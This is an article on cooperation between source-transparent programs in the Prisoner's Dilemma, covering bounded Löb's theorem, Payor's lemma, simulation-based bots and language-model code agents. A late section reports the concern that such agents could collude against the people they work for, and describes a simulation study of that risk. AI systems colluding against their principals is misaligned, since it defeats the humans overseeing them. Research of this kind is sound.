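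6. By steps 4 and 5, PA proves p[k] for all large k.

The argument works because one general proof covers every k. Adapting that proof to a particular k lengthens it by only a few times the number of digits in k, while the search limit grows as fast as k.

Duclaux and colleagues replaced the assumption about verification with a theorem about a specific proof system. They showed that the number of characters needed to verify an n-character proof is bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in n. This bound is much weaker than the assumed one, but it is enough because the argument only involves verifying proofs whose length is some power of lg k, and a polynomial in such a length is still far below k when k is large. Proving the bound took about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines in their Lean development.

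### Bounded FairBots

Let p[k] be the statement "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", and let f(k) = k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's premise holds by the program's definition. PA therefore proves that p[k] holds for all large enough k. Substituting a specific k into this general proof gives a proof of p[k], which has fewer than k characters once k is large enough, so both copies find it and cooperate. Critch extended the result to agents with different source code, provided that each cooperates whenever it can find a short enough proof that the other cooperates.

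Bounded FairBot is unexploitable at every k, because it still cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. When Critch and colleagues presented the match to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95 per cent guessed after five minutes of discussion that the proof search would reach its limit and the programs would defect.

Nobody has calculated how large k must be. Levine poses this as an open problem, asking how long the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can be, given a k-character proof of the premise. A programmer could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to decide how much proof search to allow. Levine suggests starting with two specific agents in a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

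Running time is a separate difficulty, because a program that searches all strings in alphabetical order needs time exponential in the length of the proof. But the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if the cooperation proof came first in the list, both programs would stop in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that a match with a well-guided search could run on an ordinary computer. Duclaux and colleagues consider the exhaustive search impractical, and they establish the results of their matches by proving what the programs do instead of running them.

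### Surprising matches

Critch and colleagues compare FairBot, which they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), with its mirror image CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CUPODs defect against each other for large k, as they do with unlimited search, even though CUPOD seems the kinder of the two because it never exploits anyone.

Critch and colleagues advise human organisations to adopt FairBot-like policies before opening their procedures to each other. Their concern is that two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. Once their procedures are open, each may come to expect defection and respond to it. The theorems cover only formal reasoners, so this advice rests on analogy.

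Agents can cooperate without being certain of their opponent's move. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, two such agents both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, these figures are 0.8 and 0.81.

Two more agents look for proofs of conditional statements. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. It cooperates with its copy and with FairBot. DIMCID defects if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. The table shows what Critch and colleagues knew about some harder cases and what Duclaux and colleagues later proved for their system.

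| Case | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot against CUPOD | conjecture: FairBot defects, CUPOD cooperates | conjecture proved |
| DIMCID against CooperateBot | stated as mutual cooperation | DIMCID defects |
| FairBot against DIMCID | open | both defect |
| CUPOD against CIMCIC | open | depends on a problem about proof length |
| Bounded PrudentBot | existence open | exists, but some of its matches depend on the same problem |

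For large k, DIMCID defects against every opponent. It is easy to mistakenly expect it to cooperate with CooperateBot, because CooperateBot never defects. Let p mean that DIMCID defects and q that its opponent defects. "If DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is then equivalent to p ∨ q, so DIMCID's condition is p ↔ □ₖ(p ∨ q). A proof of p gives a slightly longer proof of p ∨ q, which makes DIMCID defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, p is therefore provable for large k, whatever q is.

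Symmetry suggests that FairBot and CUPOD take opposite actions against each other. Critch and colleagues saw a gap in this argument, because exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues designed a proof system without the gap. It has a constant for each action, and its only axiom about these constants is that one is 0 and the other is 1, in either order. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. FairBot's search therefore succeeds exactly when CUPOD's mirrored search does, so one program cooperates and the other defects. Since FairBot is unexploitable, it is the one that defects. This holds for every k, and a table of levels gives the same result for unlimited search.

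With unlimited proof search, CIMCIC is equivalent to FairBot, so it also defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. This outcome is no longer certain when proof length is limited, because it depends on whether one program can prove within the limit that the other's search fails.

### Proving that a search fails

Only a successful search produces a proof that other programs can verify. When a search with limit k fails, there may be no proof of at most k characters that shows what the searching program does as a result. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program they call AntiBot. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So its search fails and it defects, but no proof of at most k characters shows this,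 because AntiBot would have found it.

Duclaux and colleagues settled the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings of twelve programs. In the other nine, a search succeeds only if their proof system can prove, in about n characters, that it contains no proof of a contradiction of up to n characters. Such a proof must have at least n^δ characters for some positive δ, but no one knows whether one of about n characters exists.

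PrudentBot is among the programs affected because its second check on a FairBot requires a proof that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. Bounded PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy if a short enough proof exists, and otherwise they all defect. The original PrudentBot avoids the problem by using PA+1 for this check. The proof would be short in PA+1, but the bounded programs in the Lean library all use one proof system.

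### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

Payor's lemma is that PA proves x if it proves □(□x → x) → x. The lemma does not require showing that PA can verify its own proofs in limited space, which is the most demanding part of the bounded Löb's theorem. With x again standing for "everyone in the group cooperates", Critch reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy". On this reading, a group that cooperates whenever it is verifiably trustworthy does cooperate.

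*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses the lemma to show that a group of three agents cooperates, and estimates that the proofs are about three times more efficient than proofs that use Löb's theorem. Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) describes five related ways to build such agents.

A commenter on the first of these posts proved the lemma with possible worlds. Suppose □(□x → x) → x holds at every world but x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) is false at u, so u sees a world v where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning shows that v sees a world where x is false. But □x is true at v, so x is true at every world v sees, which is a contradiction. Unlike proofs about GL, this one doesn't assume that accessibility is transitive or that it has no infinite chains.

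The lemma adapts easily to a length limit. Suppose each agent cooperates if it finds a proof of □ⱼx → x of at most k characters, where j is slightly smaller than k. If x has a proof of at most j characters, adding a few lines gives a proof of □ⱼx → x of at most k characters, so the agents cooperate. This argument establishes □ⱼx → x, and PA can prove it for all large k at once. As before, substituting a particular k adds few characters, so for large k the agents find the proof and cooperate.

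However, these agents may be less safe than bounded FairBots. The two designs are equivalent with unlimited search, but they can behave differently when search is limited. Against DefectBot, x is false, and PA can prove □ⱼx → x by showing that x has no proof of at most j characters. If that proof fits within k characters, the agent cooperates and DefectBot exploits it. The proof fits if j is so much smaller than k that there is room for an exhaustive check. If j is close to k, the agent's safety depends on the same open problem as PrudentBot's cooperation. Bounded FairBot doesn't have this weakness, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates.

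### From proofs to probabilities

Real agents are rarely certain about each other, so it would be useful to replace "PA proves x" with "the agent assigns x a probability of at least 0.9". Löb's theorem does not carry over, because its proof combines two boxed statements to derive a third, and if A and A → B each have probability 0.9, B may have a probability of only 0.8. Payor's lemma requires only that y is at least as probable as x whenever x provably implies y, that the agent is certain of theorems, and that it can prove its own probabilities behave this way.

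*Comparing Payor & Löb* gives another reason to prefer the lemma. An agent confident that two theories are sound should not care much which one it uses, but when agents cooperate through Löb's theorem, the choice of theory can determine whether they cooperate.

Abram Demski proved a probabilistic version of Payor's Lemma in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, but had not confirmed that its assumptions were reasonable. In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) tried to provide a setting where those assumptions hold, using a framework that Paul Christiano proposed in 2012. In that framework, a probability function assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about the function itself. In the post's preface, Kumar stands by only "some of the core intuitions". The wiki entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes cooperation under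 uncertainty as something the lemma would provide "if it works out".

### Simulation as an alternative

Oesterheld's ε-grounded Fair Bot uses no proofs. It cooperates immediately with probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these bots meet, the chance that the simulations go deeper than n layers is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε = 0.01, the average is 100 layers, and about 0.7 per cent of matches need more than 500. Both bots always cooperate, even though each has only a 1 per cent chance of cooperating without running a simulation.

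A larger ε shortens the match but makes exploitation more attractive. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting against this program gives no higher expected payoff than cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/2. With Oesterheld's slightly different payoffs, the limit is 2/3.

FairBot cooperates with this simulator, and so does the version of PrudentBot that tolerates a small chance of cooperation with DefectBot. Oesterheld shows that CIMCIC is compatible with all three. Any two of these four programs form an equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

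CIMCIC cooperates with the simulator, and showing this does not require Löb's theorem. CIMCIC has to prove that if it cooperates, so does the simulator, and PA proves this from the simulator's definition. To handle randomness in PA, Oesterheld treats each program as a deterministic one that also reads an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/8, for instance, the simulator cooperates at once when the first three bits are all 0, so a proof only has to consider whether they are.

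These results assume unlimited proof search, but PrudentBot's check on the simulator should remain easy when proof length is limited. The simulator defects against DefectBot because it runs DefectBot and copies its move, not because a proof search has failed, so PA can prove that the simulator defects without assuming PA's consistency.

| | Bounded FairBot | ε-grounded Fair Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | a sound proof system and a large enough limit | random bits and an opponent that halts |
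| Time against a copy | exponential in the proof length, unless something guides the search | 1/ε layers on average |
| Against DefectBot | always defects | cooperates with probability ε |
| Against cooperative code that is hard to analyse | defects | cooperates |
| With three or more players | same argument as for two | simulations can multiply without end |

Whether simulation or proof search takes less computation depends on the opponent. A simulator that meets a bounded FairBot usually has to run FairBot's entire proof search. FairBot needs only a short proof about the simulator, but it has to find that proof. Critch and colleagues regard FairBot's refusal to cooperate with code it cannot analyse as an advantage, since it gives programmers a reason to write code that others can verify. But if a programmer's opponents are already large and untidy, the same refusal is a reason to use simulation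 instead.

### Language models and program games

Levine's 2026 invitation to mathematicians introduces cooperation between AI systems with two FairBots. It presents the theorem as a proof of concept, because agents that can read each other's code might cooperate in ways that people cannot. Levine adds that they might also collude against the people they work for. For agents that cannot finish a proof in time, the survey suggests logical induction, which would let an agent estimate, while still searching, how likely its opponent is to cooperate.

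Duclaux and colleagues use a population of eight programs, including bounded FairBot and CUPOD, to study the risk of collusion. Mutual cooperation represents collusion, and programs that score above average become more common. When programs could read each other's code, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. FairBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players always chose it with probability at least 1/9.

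Each program then received only partial information about its opponent, as probabilities for the eight possibilities. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. With a threshold of 0.8 and information that reflected how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent. When it removed 48 per cent, every simulated population reached full cooperation.

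Lean checked the results of all the individual matches except two, which depend on the open problem about proof length. The main analysis assumes that no short proof exists for those two. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 per cent of populations with full access to the code still reached full cooperation. The evidence for the effect of transparency comes from simulations of eight small programs. Duclaux and colleagues expect large language models to show the same pattern but have not tested this.

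The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code in about two months. Lean checks every step of the proofs, so accepting the theorems does not require trusting the models.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a language model instead of a proof search to analyse the other player's program. They argue that one neural network cannot use another's millions of parameters as a description of its behaviour, whereas a language model can read source code. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini one player's program and asked it to write a program for the other player that responds well to it. The model revised its program using error messages and scores from test games, and then the players swapped roles.

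In three games with three actions per player, the programs quickly reached the best joint result. The total payoff was 6 in the simplest game and 22 in one with heavy penalties for failed coordination. In a harder task, where two agents must collect food together on a grid, performance was unstable. Some runs came close to the best score of about 0.554, but the average fell in later rounds. The method returned the programs from the 16th revision because they had scored highest.

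Lin and colleagues present provability logic as theoretical background and their method as a relaxation of it, but they prove nothing about what their programs do. The language model sees the other player's code while writing a program, but the finished program does not read its opponent. In all these tasks, both players want the same outcome, so neither can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. The experiments therefore test whether a language model can write code that coordinates with other code, but do not show whether it could replace FairBot's proof in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

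Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (NeurIPS 2025) with first using language models to read opponents' code in this way. That paper tested, mainly through prompting and in simple matrix games, how language models play when each can see the other's source code.
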